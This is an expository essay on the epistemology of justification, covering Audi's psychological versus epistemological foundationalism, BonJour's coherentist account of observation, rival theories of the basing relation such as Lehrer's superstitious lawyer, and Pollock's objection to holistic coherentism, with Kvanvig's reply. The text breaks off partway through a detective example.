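A coherentist who takes this position accepts *psychological foundationalism*, the view that anyone who has beliefs has some that she did not infer from others. Audi argues for this view by noting that when one belief rests on another, the supporting belief strengthens the person's conviction, helps explain why she holds the conclusion, and helps her remember it. No belief can do this for itself, so a set of beliefs cannot support itself in a circle. Nor can a human mind contain an endless series of beliefs. Some beliefs must therefore come from another source, such as perception. The coherentist rejects *epistemological foundationalism*, the further claim that anyone who has knowledge has some that is epistemically direct. Audi does not think these two positions conflict, since what a belief depends on psychologically may well differ from what it depends on as evidence.

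The father's remarks about his neighbours and his hearing are stated reasons but not operative grounds, because his belief that music is playing would have arisen without them. If the coherentist is right, they can still be part of what justifies that belief. So a coherentist should not treat a mismatch between the stated reason and the operative ground of a perceptual belief as a fault in itself.

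### Sellars and BonJour on observation

Distinguishing how a belief arises from how it is justified allows for the coherentist position, but does not explain how other beliefs could justify one that nobody inferred from them. Wilfrid Sellars proposed an explanation in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). On his account, someone who says "This is green" expresses knowledge only if she tends, in normal circumstances, to say it when something green is in front of her, and knows that she is reliable in this way. A well-trained parrot could meet the first condition but not the second.

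Sellars called the step from a stimulus, such as light from a green tie, to a report or belief a "language-entry transition". BonJour built his theory of observation on this idea. He described beliefs that arise this way as "caused from outside the system of beliefs but justified only from within" (quoted in Hauptli, 2013, *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge*). He added that their justification depends on their having this sort of cause. On his theory, the cause enters the justification through what the person believes about it.

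BonJour called a belief "cognitively spontaneous" if it arises without inference. Suppose a woman glances at a desk and spontaneously believes that there is a red book on it. According to BonJour, the following argument is available to her:

1. She has a spontaneous visual belief, of a certain kind, that there is a red book on the desk.
2. Certain conditions hold. For example, the light is good and the desk is close.
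3. Spontaneous visual beliefs of that kind are very likely to be true in those conditions.
4. Her belief that there is a red book on the desk is therefore very likely to be true.
5. So there is probably a red book on the desk.

The kind in question might be beliefs about the colour and shape of medium-sized objects. BonJour also described spontaneous beliefs for which no such argument is available. Someone might believe that the car that just went by was a Lotus, but that belief is too specialised for ordinary eyesight to be a reliable guide. Someone else might believe that a distant figure is a friend, or that they see a fat man in a hall of mirrors, but the conditions are wrong for judging either. All of these beliefs may arise as effortlessly as the belief about the book, so spontaneity alone does not justify them.

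Each premise needs support, and BonJour insisted that it come from the woman's own beliefs. The third premise is a psychological law about observers, and she supports it as people support other scientific laws. She supports the second with many beliefs about her surroundings. Some of those are also observations, such as the belief that the lamp is on, so the justification of one observation depends on others. On a linear view of justification, this would threaten a regress or a circle. BonJour could allow it because he thought that justification belongs to the whole system of beliefs.

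The first premise is that she has the belief, that it is of the relevant kind, and that it is spontaneous. As evidence that it is spontaneous, BonJour pointed out that she finds no other beliefs that could plausibly have served as premises for it, and has no belief that she inferred it. He also appealed to how detailed observations can be. A chemist may predict that a milky-white precipitate will form in a test tube. When it does, the chemist sees a particular shade of white settling in particular swirls, and would struggle to find premises from which she could have derived all that.

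This is reasonable evidence, but it works better for cases like the test tube than for opinions. The doctor's hunch that her patient has thyroid disease is not specific in this way. If she finds no premises for it, she may have made no inference or made one without noticing.

### Taking one's own beliefs for granted

To use the argument about the book, the woman must know what she believes. BonJour thought it makes no sense to ask how she knows that her belief that she hears a noise has that content, because the question already assumes that she has the belief. But she also needs to know whether her beliefs are coherent as a whole, which requires a grasp of all of them. BonJour assumed that each person's grasp of her own beliefs is approximately correct, and called this the *Doxastic Presumption*.

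Alvin Plantinga concludes in *BonJourian Coherentism* that BonJour's project is conditional: it shows what would follow about the justification of a person's other beliefs if she were roughly right about what she believes, but not that she is right. BonJour did not offer a justification for this assumption or claim that her beliefs about her own beliefs have any independent justification.

The presumption allows for isolated mistakes, which a person can correct by reflecting on the rest of what she believes. But suppose the woman believes there is a red book on the desk because a friend told her, and mistakenly thinks she believes it because she saw it. The first premise is then false, and she doesn't realize it. BonJour set such cases aside by assuming that a person's conception of her situation matches the facts. Hauptli objects that BonJour himself had used the possibility of such mismatches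 against foundationalists. Setting these cases aside is also awkward because later experiments found that people can be wrong about where their views come from.

If the woman were mostly wrong about which beliefs she has, she might find that the beliefs she attributes to herself are coherent when her actual beliefs are not. Checking one self-attributed belief against others would not help, since those would be suspect too. Her actual beliefs might still be coherent by luck, but she would not have the access to them that BonJour requires for justification.

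Plantinga also thinks that BonJour arbitrarily favours reason over other sources of belief. BonJour's coherentism covers only empirical beliefs. He accepted that people can simply see that some claims, such as 2 + 1 = 3, are necessarily true, and he required no further reason to trust that insight. Plantinga asks why perception, memory and introspection don't deserve the same trust. He cites the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, who wrote that reason and perception "came both out of the same shop". Plantinga suggests a partial answer on the sceptic's behalf. People know that their senses have sometimes misled them, but nobody knows of a case where someone comfortable believed he was in severe pain. This answer does not help BonJour much, though, because it supports trusting introspection about pain as well as reason.

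A related objection concerns BonJour's requirement that a person with a justified belief also have justified beliefs that it has a certain feature and that beliefs with that feature are likely to be true. Howard-Snyder points out in *On BonJour* that the requirement also applies to those two beliefs, then to the beliefs that justify them, and so on. A person would need infinitely many justified beliefs, most of them too complicated for a human to understand. BonJour could stop the series by treating some beliefs about one's own beliefs as part of the presumption. But they would then help to justify other beliefs without being justified themselves, and it is hard to see why that is more acceptable than a chain of reasons that ends in an unjustified belief.

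### How BonJour came to give up the theory

To keep coherent fantasies from counting as justified, BonJour proposed the *Observation Requirement*, under which a system of beliefs must attribute high reliability to a reasonable variety of spontaneous beliefs. Susan Haack argued in *Coherentism Discomposed* that this requirement is ambiguous between a reading that is compatible with coherentism but does not guarantee any input from experience, and one that guarantees this input but is no longer coherentist.

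*Lecture 17* illustrates the problem with Magic Feldman, who has all the beliefs of the basketball player Magic Johnson but all the experiences of the philosopher Richard Feldman. If Johnson's beliefs are coherent, so are Magic Feldman's, but it seems absurd that Magic Feldman's beliefs about the game are justified. It does not help to require that he also believe his beliefs about the ball arose spontaneously and in good light, because he could believe that too.

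BonJour had replied in his book that a system must actually be believed and applied. He suggested that an arbitrary system would not stay coherent in practice, since the spontaneous beliefs it predicted would not occur. Twelve years later, BonJour (1997) withdrew this reply in *Haack on Justification and Experience*. To notice whether a spontaneous belief has occurred, a person needs an introspective awareness of her own beliefs that does not itself rest on coherence, and a coherentist is not entitled to assume such awareness. If she has only a belief that the spontaneous belief occurred, any number of rival systems could contain a similar belief. BonJour gave up thoroughgoing coherentism, though he still expected the correct theory to have a major coherentist component.

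The objection defeats BonJour's account of observation but not the wedge strategy. *Lecture 17* describes an alternative on which a perceptual experience can support a belief only in combination with another belief. For example, the woman's experience of something red would support her belief about the book only if combined with a belief such as that the light is normal. Her belief about the book would then be psychologically direct and epistemically indirect, as the wedge strategy requires. Magic Feldman would no longer be a counterexample, because his experiences do not fit his beliefs. This alternative is still a form of coherentism, since no belief is justified without support from others, but it gives experience a justifying role that BonJour's theory did not.

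### Having, giving and showing a justification

A three-year-old who sees a dog in the garden seems justified in believing that there is one, though she has no views about whether spontaneous visual beliefs formed in good light are reliable. If she needs BonJour's argument to be justified, then she is not justified, and Hauptli notes that adults who have never studied the physiology of vision may not be either. BonJour allowed that a person's grasp of her reasons may be only implicit. But if the child's readiness to look again at dusk counts as an implicit grasp of the argument, then, as Hauptli also worries, the requirement becomes empty.

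Audi thinks such requirements confuse having a justification with being able to produce one. "Her belief is justified" can mean that the belief has a certain property, or that someone has gone through the process of justifying it. A person can have a good character without being able to prove it to a critic. In the same way, Audi argues, someone who sees a green field in front of her in broad daylight would still be justified in believing it is there, even if she were dumbfounded when asked what justifies her belief.

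On his account, a person *has* a justification if something makes her belief justified, and she *gives* a justification if she cites that thing, for example by saying that she sees the field. She *shows* that she is justified if she also argues that what she has cited is enough to justify the belief. Mattey explains that showing this requires beliefs about her own beliefs and about the standards for justification. Giving a justification can end a series of questions, but showing that she is justified cannot, because each claim about what justifies a belief invites a further challenge.

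The person looking at the field may have no belief that she sees it until someone asks. On Audi's account, she has only a disposition to form that belief, and the question prompts her to form it. The reason she states is therefore partly new, but it can still identify the experience of seeing, which justified her original belief all along. So stating a reason only when questioned does not show that she made it up.

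Audi draws a parallel distinction between two forms of the regress problem. In the *dialectical* form, someone challenges a person with "How do you know?" and she has to defend herself. In the *structural* form, the question is what her knowledge in fact rests on. Suppose a man knows that someone was injured in a car accident because Janet, a witness, told him. The answer to the structural question is Janet's testimony. But if a sceptic challenges him, he has to argue that Janet is a trustworthy witness and that he knows she is. Audi thinks the dialectical form favours coherentism, since it is hard to see how claims about one's own knowledge could be directly justified. The structural form is more neutral, because although it seems to suit foundationalism, a coherentist can say that the man's knowledge rests on a coherent pattern of beliefs.

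On this diagnosis, BonJour's argument about the red book describes what the woman would need in order to show that she is justified, and he wrongly required it for her to be justified at all. He required it because he held that it is irresponsible to accept a belief without a good reason to think it true. The case of Norman, who has no reason to trust his clairvoyance, supports this view, since many people judge Norman unjustified however reliable his power is. Plantinga replies that someone who seems to remember having breakfast, and knows of nothing wrong with his memory, does not seem irresponsible for believing this without looking for supporting evidence.

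Both judgments are plausible, so each side has to explain why the cases differ. A coherentist can say that everyone has plenty of background evidence that memory works, while Norman has none about clairvoyance. A foundationalist can say that memory justifies beliefs by itself, and that Norman's belief is unjustified because he has good reason to doubt that anyone is clairvoyant.

### Heat and friction

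The foundationalist's explanation depends on a difference between needing support and needing an absence of objections. Audi compares a belief to a well. The owner depends on rain for his water and also, in a sense, on nobody poisoning the well, but only the rain supplies water. Similarly, someone who seems to see a green field but feels only smooth ground under her feet may lose her justification for believing that the field is there. It does not follow that her justification originally came from the absence of such conflicts, or from coherence with her other beliefs. The same distinction explains the case of the doctor with blurred sight. Her knowledge of the eye drops would undermine her justification for believing what she read on the screen, even if reading the screen would ordinarily be enough.

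Audi can make this reply because his foundationalism is modest. Audi (2018), in *The Role of Fallibility and Defeasibility in Moderate Foundationalism*, notes that he has argued since at least the late 1970s that foundational beliefs need not be infallible or immune to later objections.

Coherentists can point out that justified beliefs seem to come with supporting beliefs, or at least with dispositions to form them. Audi grants that coherence may always accompany justification, but he compares it to the heat that friction produces, "a necessary product of it, but not part of what constitutes it" (quoted in Mattey). On his view, perception and reason justify beliefs, and the resulting beliefs tend to fit together because both are sources of information about the same world. Coherentists reply that the fit justifies the beliefs, and that perception contributes by supplying beliefs that fit.

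In ordinary life the two accounts are hard to tell apart, since people's coherent beliefs nearly always come from experience and reason. Audi therefore imagines creatures whose beliefs are highly coherent but have no such origin, and judges that these beliefs would not be justified. This is strong evidence against the theory that coherence among beliefs is sufficient for justification, but not against the version of coherentism that also requires experiences to fit the beliefs, since that version also implies that the creatures' beliefs are unjustified.

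Deciding between that version and Audi's requires a case in which someone has the right experience but no supporting beliefs. Audi considers a person who, for a moment, has only one belief, that music is playing. Coherentists object that this is impossible, since nobody could believe it without a concept of sound and many related beliefs. Audi replies that what a person needs in order to have a belief is different from what justifies it. This reply is compatible with the definition of a basic belief that Howard-Snyder and Coffman give in *Three Arguments Against Foundationalism*. On that definition, a basic belief owes its justification to something other than the person's other beliefs or the relations among their contents, so a belief could be basic even if nobody could have it without having others.

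Koons argues for a stronger dependence in *A Fatal Dilemma for Direct Realist Foundationalism*. He holds that an observational belief, whether about a simple quality such as colour or a more complex fact about an object, is justified only if the person already has other knowledge or justified beliefs. If he is right, the three-year-old's belief about the dog is justified only if she already has such knowledge or beliefs, perhaps about what dogs look like. She may well have them, so this requirement is more plausible than BonJour's. But her case would count in favour of coherentism only if they supported her belief about the dog, rather than merely allowing her to form it.

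## What makes a reason the one a belief is held for

Anna and Barry are taking the same epistemology course, and both have done exceptionally well in their papers and exams. Each expects to get an A, Anna because of her results so far and Barry because he hopes it is true. Ye, in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, observes that Anna's belief seems better than Barry's although her evidence is no stronger. Most epistemologists explain the difference by the basing relation. Only Anna has doxastic justification, because Barry's results play no part in why he believes he will get an A.

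In everyday cases, it hardly matters how one defines the basing relation. Bondy and Carter, in *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, point out that people who regard something as a good reason for a belief usually hold the belief because of it. Theories that define basing by what causes the belief therefore usually give the same answer as theories that define it by what the person thinks of her reasons. The answers differ when a reason causes someone's belief without her being aware of it, or when she recognises a good reason that plays no part in causing her belief. In such cases, the reason she states can easily differ from the one she holds the belief for.

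### Reasons as causes

Turri, in *Believing For a Reason*, argues that a reason for which someone believes something must be among the causes of the belief. Suppose you thought a juror believed the defendant guilty because of eyewitness testimony, then learned that the testimony made no difference to whether he believed it or how strongly. You would conclude that the testimony was not his reason. Turri also describes a master butcher who can judge the weight of a slab of meat to within a pound by eye. When he looks at a slab on a scale, he could learn that it weighs about 25 pounds from the reading or from his own skilled glance, but he forms his belief in only one of these ways. Something must make that one his reason rather than the other. Causation would explain both this and why reasons make a difference to belief. Evans, in *The problem of the basing relation*, starts from the similar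 observation that "beliefs stand or fall with their bases", but develops it into a theory about dispositions.

But not every cause of a belief is a reason for it. Alvin Plantinga imagines suddenly seeing Sylvia, which rattles him so much that he drops his tea and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not his reason for that belief. Philosophers call this kind of route from one belief to another a *deviant causal chain*, and a causal theory has to explain how it differs from a normal one.

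McCain (2011), in *The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation*, uses an account of causation developed by James Woodward. Roughly, one thing causes another if an ideal experimenter could change the second by changing the first, without affecting the second in any other way. On McCain's theory, a belief rests on a set of good reasons, in the way justification requires, if it meets three conditions:

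1. Each reason is a *direct cause* of the belief. An experimenter who held everything else fixed could change the belief by changing that reason.
2. Each reason is an *actual cause* of the belief. It makes a difference in the circumstances that in fact produced or sustain the belief, once one allows for backup causes.
3. The reasons are enough by themselves. The belief would remain if the experimenter kept them and removed all its other direct causes.

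If the experimenter keeps Plantinga's leg scalded but removes his belief that he sees Sylvia, Plantinga still believes that his leg hurts. The belief about Sylvia is therefore not a direct cause of that belief, and the theory correctly implies that it is not his reason for it.

The theory also handles mixed motives. Suppose Barry expects an A both because of his results and because of his hope, and either would have been enough. If McCain's experimenter removes the hope, whether Barry expects an A depends on the results, so his belief is based on them. Simply asking whether he would still expect an A without the results would miss this, because the hope would sustain the belief. If the results contributed to the belief but could not have sustained it without the hope, the third condition fails. Turri is more lenient and counts any part of the cause as one of the person's reasons, provided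 the causation is not deviant. Researchers ask a similar question about language models when they alter a model's written reasoning to see whether its answer changes.

One drawback of requiring direct causes is that a belief need not be based on the earlier steps of the reasoning that led to it. If Sally infers Q from P and then T from Q, an experimenter who holds her belief in Q fixed can remove her belief in P without affecting her belief in T. McCain accepts that her belief in T is not based on her belief in P, but adds that it still depends on P for its justification, because her belief in Q does.

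Turri gives an example that is harder for McCain's account. Because of a random fault in his brain, Wilt's belief that the lettuce has wilted directly causes him to believe that the Patriots will win twelve games this season, with no other mental state in between. The lettuce is plainly not his reason, but his belief about it seems to be a direct and actual cause, which is all that McCain requires for basing in general. McCain discusses a similar case of strange wiring in the brain and holds that the wiring doesn't matter as long as the right mental states cause the belief. That is plausible when those states are good evidence for the belief, but much less plausible in Wilt's case.

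According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, Turri's own solution is that a person holds a belief for a reason only if the reason's causing the belief manifests the person's cognitive traits. These are habits of forming beliefs, such as trusting one's eyes or reasoning in a certain pattern. Wilt's case fails this condition because he has no habit of drawing conclusions about football from lettuce. But Ye describes Joe, who always runs when he believes he is late for class, and always believes he is running when he runs. Joe has a settled habit of believing he is running when he believes he is late, yet being late is not his reason for believing he is running.

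Ye concludes that whether a belief is based on a reason depends on why the reason causes the belief, not on the route by which it does so. On this theory, a belief is based on a reason if the reason causes the belief because the person thinks the reason supports that belief. Similarly, a mouse click triggers a change on the screen only because engineers built the computer in a certain way. Anna's results trigger her belief about her grade because she thinks that such results make an A likely. Joe, by contrast, doesn't think that being late is evidence that he is running.

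### Basing a belief well

Ye also proposes that a belief is properly based only if the underlying belief that the evidence supports it is justified. On this view, the guilty verdict of Miss Improper, the juror who relied on tea leaves to judge what her evidence showed, would not be properly based, because her belief that the evidence supports it is unjustified. A detective may lose proper basing in the same way when he learns that someone has put a reasoning-impairing drug in his coffee. The fingerprints still point to the same suspect, but he can no longer trust his judgment that they do.

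This may also explain an example from *The Holism of Doxastic Justification* (Demircioğlu 2025). Thomas believes that it will rain tomorrow on the basis of a reliable weather report. He also believes that it will rain in a week and in a month, and gives the same report about tomorrow as his reason. Demircioğlu judges that even Thomas's belief about tomorrow is unjustified, and concludes that the justification of one belief depends on how the person uses the same reason elsewhere. But if Thomas thinks that the report supports rain on any day, then his view that it supports rain tomorrow rests on a mistake, and Ye's condition already excludes the case.

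One objection to such a theory is that young children may lack the beliefs about support that it requires. Ye replies that these beliefs can be unconscious and need not involve the concept of evidence, so the three-year-old who sees a dog in the garden may well have one. If a two-year-old has no such belief, Ye doubts that the child's perceptual beliefs are properly based. The theory may also lead to a regress, since a justified belief about support would seem to need its own proper basis. Ye ends the regress with basic rules, such as the rule for inferring Q from P and "if P then Q". Ye holds that people are justified in believing these rules without basing that belief on anything further, which is much like the foundationalist's answer to the original regress.

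On this theory, if Barry does not think that hoping for an A makes getting one more likely, his belief is not based on his hope, even though the hope produced it. Ye accepts this odd consequence, and denies that anyone can base a belief on something while thinking it has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Barry's hope would then be an operative ground of his belief but not a reason for which he holds it.

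### The superstitious lawyer

In 1971, Keith Lehrer presented the best-known objection to causal theories. In his example, all the evidence indicates that a lawyer's client committed the first seven of eight grisly murders, and everyone believes that he committed the eighth too. The lawyer, who has absolute faith in tarot cards, concludes from a reading that his client is innocent of the eighth murder. He then re-examines the evidence and finds a complicated but valid argument that proves it, which he understands and sees is successful. But the crimes are so horrible that he, like everyone else, badly wants to believe that one man killed all eight victims. Only his faith in the cards overcomes that desire. The argument could not have done so, and without his faith he would think his client guilty.

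Lehrer held that the argument gives the lawyer knowledge. If he is right, and if knowledge requires a belief based on good reasons, then the lawyer's belief must be based on an argument that does nothing to cause it. Mittag (2002) notes in *On the Causal-Doxastic Theory of the Basing Relation* that Lehrer's account of the case changed. In 1971 Lehrer argued that the lawyer needed a correct answer to how he knows. He did not claim that the lawyer's justification was based on the argument until 1974. The earlier version ties knowledge more closely to the reason a person can state than to how he came to believe.

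Marshall Swain tried to accommodate the case without giving up the link between reasons and causes. On his *counterfactual theory*, a belief is based on a reason that either causes it or would have caused it in suitable circumstances. To test whether a reason would have caused a belief, we imagine that the actual cause was absent but the person still had both the belief and the reason, changing as little else as possible. If the lawyer had believed in his client's innocence without consulting the cards, he could not have had his desire to think the client guilty, since it would have prevented the belief. Without that desire, the argument would have convinced him, so on Swain's theory his actual belief is based on the argument.

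Turri objects that something may make no actual difference even though it would have made one in other circumstances. In his example, Curt Schilling pitches the Red Sox to a 2–0 win while Pedro Martinez sits in the clubhouse. Martinez would have pitched and won if Schilling had not played, but he contributes nothing to this win.

Joseph Tolliver's pendulum case is a more direct counterexample to Swain's theory. A physics student measures a pendulum's length and uses it to calculate the period, the time the pendulum takes to complete a swing. She knows that she could also calculate the length from the period. Her belief about the period is based on her belief about the length, and not the other way round. But if the measurement had not caused her belief about the length, and she had still held both beliefs, her belief about the period would have caused her belief about the length. The theory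 therefore seems to imply that each belief is based on the other. A defender could reply that the student would have to make a further inference from the period to the length, and that the test should not allow such additions. The defender would then need a principled account of which changes the test allows.

Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, adds a case in which a lawyer finds the same argument, which shows that the client could not have obtained the murder weapon. She dismisses it because the cards have convinced her that her client is innocent solely because of his character. If she had not consulted the cards, she would not have doubted the argument, and it would have caused her to believe in his innocence. Korcz argues that Swain's theory therefore counts her belief as based on an argument she rejects.

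### Reasons as what a person takes to be reasons

Tolliver instead proposed a *doxastic theory*, which defines basing by what the person believes about her reasons. On his account, a belief is based on a reason if the person accepts the reason, believes that it is evidence for the belief, and would become more confident in her estimate of the belief's likelihood if she were accepting the reason for the first time. In the pendulum case, the student's belief about the length fails the last condition, because she worked out the period from the length and so the period gives her no new ground for confidence about the length.

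But people can acquire beliefs about their reasons in strange ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ezekiel, who believes whatever his cult leader, Exidor, tells him. Exidor tells him that his faith in God is good evidence for all his other beliefs, and Ezekiel accepts this. It would be absurd to conclude that his beliefs about the weather or his breakfast are now based on his belief in God. Tolliver's condition about confidence may not rule out this case, since someone so trusting might well become more confident of everything.

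Turri argues that a doxastic theory also rules out a familiar kind of irrationality. In one example, Martin thinks that there is water beneath the surface of Mars and that the conditions for life are abundant throughout the universe, and he judges each to be good evidence for life elsewhere. But he is exhausted from months on the academic job market, and the thought about Mars has no effect on him, so he believes in life elsewhere only because he thinks the conditions for it are abundant. A doxastic theory implies that he believes in it for both reasons.

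Keith Korcz combined the two approaches in his *causal-doxastic theory*. A belief can be based on a reason because the reason causes it in a suitable way and the person has not rejected the reason. It can also be based on one because the person is aware that the reason is good, provided this awareness comes from the reason and the belief themselves. The lawyer meets this last condition because he has studied the argument, but Ezekiel does not, because his view of his reasons comes from Exidor.

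Critics say this theory is ad hoc, because it joins two unrelated conditions to get the right verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reply on Korcz's behalf. Basing a belief on a reason means taking proper account of the reason, and people can do this either by letting it influence what they believe or by reflecting on what it shows. It would be strange if such reflection were irrelevant. This explains what the two conditions have in common, but a causal theorist can still object that someone may take full account of a reason without holding the belief because of it.

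### What follows when the lawyer recites the argument

Suppose the lawyer recites the sound argument in court as his reason for believing in his client's innocence. Under these theories, whether the argument is his reason depends on what it causes or would cause, or on what he thinks of it, and the recital itself makes no difference. The table compares a lawyer who accepts the argument with one who recites it for the jury but privately dismisses it, as Korcz's doubtful lawyer does.

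| Theory | Accepts the argument he recites | Dismisses the argument he recites |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Belief not based on the argument | Not based on it |
| Swain's counterfactual theory | Based on it | Based on it, if Korcz is right |
| Tolliver's doxastic theory | Based on it | Not based on it |
| Causal-doxastic | Based on it | Not based on it |

The causal theories of McCain, Turri and Ye all imply that the first lawyer's belief is not based on the argument. He has the belief about support that Ye's theory requires, but the theory also requires the argument to cause his belief, and it does not.

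The theories also disagree about the doctor who diagnosed thyroid disease on a hunch and later cited the blood results. On the causal theories, her belief is not based on the results. But she knows that they are evidence for her diagnosis, so her belief is probably based on them according to Tolliver's theory, and probably according to Swain's and Korcz's too. The orthodox view therefore has to be combined with a theory of basing to determine whether her belief is doxastically justified.

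Many philosophers reject Lehrer's verdict on the lawyer. Alvin Goldman wrote that if he clearly imagines the lawyer believing solely because of the cards, "it seems intuitively wrong to say that he knows", or that his belief is justified. Turri agrees, and quotes Swain himself as seeing no ground for saying that the lawyer knows. But Turri admits he has found no plausible way to argue for this view without assuming what he wants to prove.

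Robert Audi did offer arguments, which Korcz reports. Audi argued that the lawyer would have believed a falsehood if the cards had pointed to guilt, would have believed in his client's innocence even if the client had been guilty, and would have accused the client's spouse if the cards had pointed to the spouse. Korcz replies that these objections depend on the cards being unreliable, and one can change the story so that they are reliable and the lawyer knows it. But then the cards also give him a good reason, and a reader who judges his belief justified may be responding to that reason instead of the argument for innocence.

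Bondy and Carter defend the lawyer by claiming that he makes a genuine inference. In their view, a person infers a conclusion from a premise if she believes both and believes that her belief in the premise is a good reason for her belief in the conclusion. They offer a simpler case, in which brain scientists have prevented the evidence of a client's innocence from affecting what his lawyer believes. She reasons carefully from the evidence and sees that it is good. Bondy and Carter think her belief in his innocence is plausibly justified. They do not claim that the superstitious lawyer has knowledge, since he could easily have drawn a different card.

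Their account of inference seems open to the Ezekiel objection. If Exidor went through Ezekiel's beliefs one by one, telling him each time that his belief in God is a good reason for that belief, Ezekiel would meet their condition for inferring all of them from his belief in God.

Mittag suggests another explanation for the intuition that a lawyer of this kind is justified. When people first hear such a story, they may assume that the good argument has come to sustain the lawyer's belief, because that is what normally happens. It is hard to imagine someone who accepts the premises, sees that they prove the conclusion, and is not influenced by them at all.

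Suppose we change the story of the two students so that Barry admits his results are excellent evidence for an A, but they still have no effect on him, and he would expect an A whatever they were. If acknowledging good evidence is enough for basing, his belief is now based on the same evidence as Anna's. Yet the original difference between them seems to remain, since her expectation depends on her results and his does not. This favours the causal theories, at least for anyone who wanted the basing relation to explain that difference. It does not settle whether a coherentist can adopt a causal theory.

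### Doubts about the basing requirement

A few philosophers have questioned whether a justified belief has to be based on a good reason. Silva and Oliveira describe an argument that Silva raised but did not endorse in 2015. Someone who saves a child in order to harm the child years later acts for bad reasons, but many moral theories imply that the rescue is morally justified, in the sense that it is permissible. If "justified" also means "permissible" when philosophers apply it to beliefs, and if the two kinds of justification have the same structure, then a belief held for bad reasons could be justified, and Barry's belief would be as justified as Anna's.

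Oliveira replies that people do not control their beliefs in the way they control their actions, so calling a belief justified means that it meets an ideal, plausibly believing the right thing for the right reason. This reply is controversial, because many epistemologists think that responding to reasons is a kind of agency even when it is not voluntary. But even if the argument Oliveira is answering succeeds, it may not change much. People judge the rescuer as well as the rescue, and think worse of a rescuer who acts from cruelty than of one who acts from kindness. One could likewise call Barry's belief permissible and still say that Anna believes well and Barry doesn't.

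### Being wrong about one's own grounds

If justification requires basing, a person can be unjustified without being able to tell. Jonathan Schaffer illustrated this in 2010 with the *debasing demon*. Unlike Descartes's demon, which makes people's beliefs false, Schaffer's can leave people with true beliefs and excellent evidence for them. But it makes them believe on an improper basis, such as a blind guess, and gives them the impression that they believe because of the evidence. In an example that Silva and Oliveira quote, a victim believes that he has hands through wishful thinking, but it seems to him that he believes it because he sees them.

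Descartes's demon could not deceive anyone about their own existence, because nobody can falsely believe that they exist. Schaffer argues that the debasing demon threatens even this belief, since a person might be wrong about her basis for holding it. The threat is greatest on a causal theory of basing, because the victim may be unable to detect what causes her belief. On Tolliver's doxastic theory, a victim who regards what he sees as evidence that he has hands may thereby base his belief on that evidence, even if the demon has changed the belief's causes. The doxastic theory is more comforting only because it leaves much less room for people to be mistaken about why they believe things.

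More ordinary mistakes about one's reasons can leave justification intact. Korcz imagines Wiley, who has studied roadrunners so much that his mind is full of images of them. He drives into the desert and sees a blur cross the road. He has learned that any small blur on that road is probably a roadrunner, and this leads him to believe that he saw one. But he mistakenly thinks he saw the bird clearly, and he cites that clear view when someone asks how he knows. Korcz holds that Wiley does know, because his belief is based on the blur and on what he has learned about roadrunners. These grounds justify his belief even though he would never mention them.

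## Whether coherentism can tell the real reason from one that is merely available

Anna and Barry have the same excellent results and both expect an A, but only Anna expects it because of the results. A foundationalist can say that the results justify the belief and that only Anna's belief is based on them. This is harder for a coherentist who thinks that a belief is justified by a whole system of beliefs, since Anna hardly seems to base her belief on everything she believes. John Pollock argued on this basis in *Contemporary Theories of Knowledge* (1986) that such a coherentist cannot distinguish a justified belief from one that is merely *justifiable*, meaning that the person has good reasons for it but does not hold it because of them. Such a belief has propositional but not doxastic justification.

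### Pollock's objection

Pollock distinguished linear from holistic coherentism, and his objection concerns only the holistic kind, which includes BonJour's 1985 theory. *In Defense of Coherentism* (Kvanvig 1997) quotes his definitions. In a *linear* theory, as in foundationalism, one belief is a reason for another because of a relation between those two beliefs. In a *holistic* theory, a person has reason to believe something only if it stands in the right relation to the set of all her beliefs, and this relation does not break down into separate relations between individual beliefs. In a later text, *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition*, Pollock adds that it makes more sense for a holist to say that someone has reason for a belief than that she has *a* reason for it.

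The objection runs as follows:

1. A belief is justified only if it is based on what justifies it.
2. According to holistic coherentism, what justifies a belief is its coherence with the person's whole system of beliefs.
3. Nobody bases a belief on her whole system, or on the belief's coherence with it.
4. So if holistic coherentism is true, no belief is justified.
5. The holist can avoid this result only by dropping the requirement that a justified belief be based on what justifies it. But then any justifiable belief that a person holds counts as justified, including Barry's.

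Pollock took basing to be at least partly causal, so a belief's coherence with the system would have to cause the person to hold it. *Laurence BonJour's Coherentism, John Pollock's Challenge, and Causal-Doxastic Epistemic Basing Relation* (Golovko, 2025) quotes his reasons for doubting that it could. A person might accept a claim because she believes it fits her system. But people seldom have beliefs about what fits their whole system, and this extra belief would itself have to fit the system, which starts a regress. Coherence might instead cause the belief even if she has no view about whether it fits, but Pollock found it hard to understand how coherence could do this in a suitable way.

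Pollock also doubted that anyone could follow a rule to believe whatever fits everything else she believes. Someone with only 300 beliefs would have 44,850 pairs to compare, and some conflicts appear only among three or more beliefs. *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition* calls such a rule "computationally infeasible". Pollock considers there whether coherentism might instead describe what a person would be justified in believing if she could complete all the relevant reasoning. But we would then need another theory of how she should reason now, and that theory would determine which of her present beliefs are justified.

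Linear coherentism escapes the objection, because people often base one belief on another. Pollock rejected it because it does not fit perception. Someone who looks at a book and judges that it is red usually has no other belief that is her reason for thinking so. Audi's wedge strategy lets the coherentist reply that background beliefs can help to justify the judgement even though she did not infer it from them. But this reply requires denying that a belief has to be based on everything that justifies it. The father who hears music, for example, does not base his belief on the fact that his neighbours are away, even if that fact helps to justify it.

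### Kvanvig's reply

Kvanvig accepts for the sake of argument that basing is causal, but denies that a justified belief has to be based on the very thing that justifies it. He suggests that it can be based on some part of the system that matters to its justification. He explains this kind of mattering with an idea from J. L. Mackie's analysis of causes. Suppose someone breaks a window by throwing a ball. The throw was not enough by itself, since an equal force on the other side of the glass would have kept the window whole. But the throw was part of a set of conditions that was enough to break the window, and that would not have been enough without the throw. Other sets of conditions could also have broken the window. Mackie called such a cause an *INUS condition*, meaning an Insufficient but Non-redundant part of an Unnecessary but Sufficient condition.

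The same structure can hold among beliefs. Suppose a detective concludes that a gardener robbed a safe, and that she has the following beliefs among many others:

- *Print*: the fingerprint on the safe is the gardener's.
- *Polish*: the housekeeper polished the safe an hour before the robbery.
- *Errand*: the gardener had no honest reason to touch the safe that day.
- *Lab*: the police laboratory rarely mismatches fingerprints.
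- *Jazz*: the detective's sister dislikes jazz.

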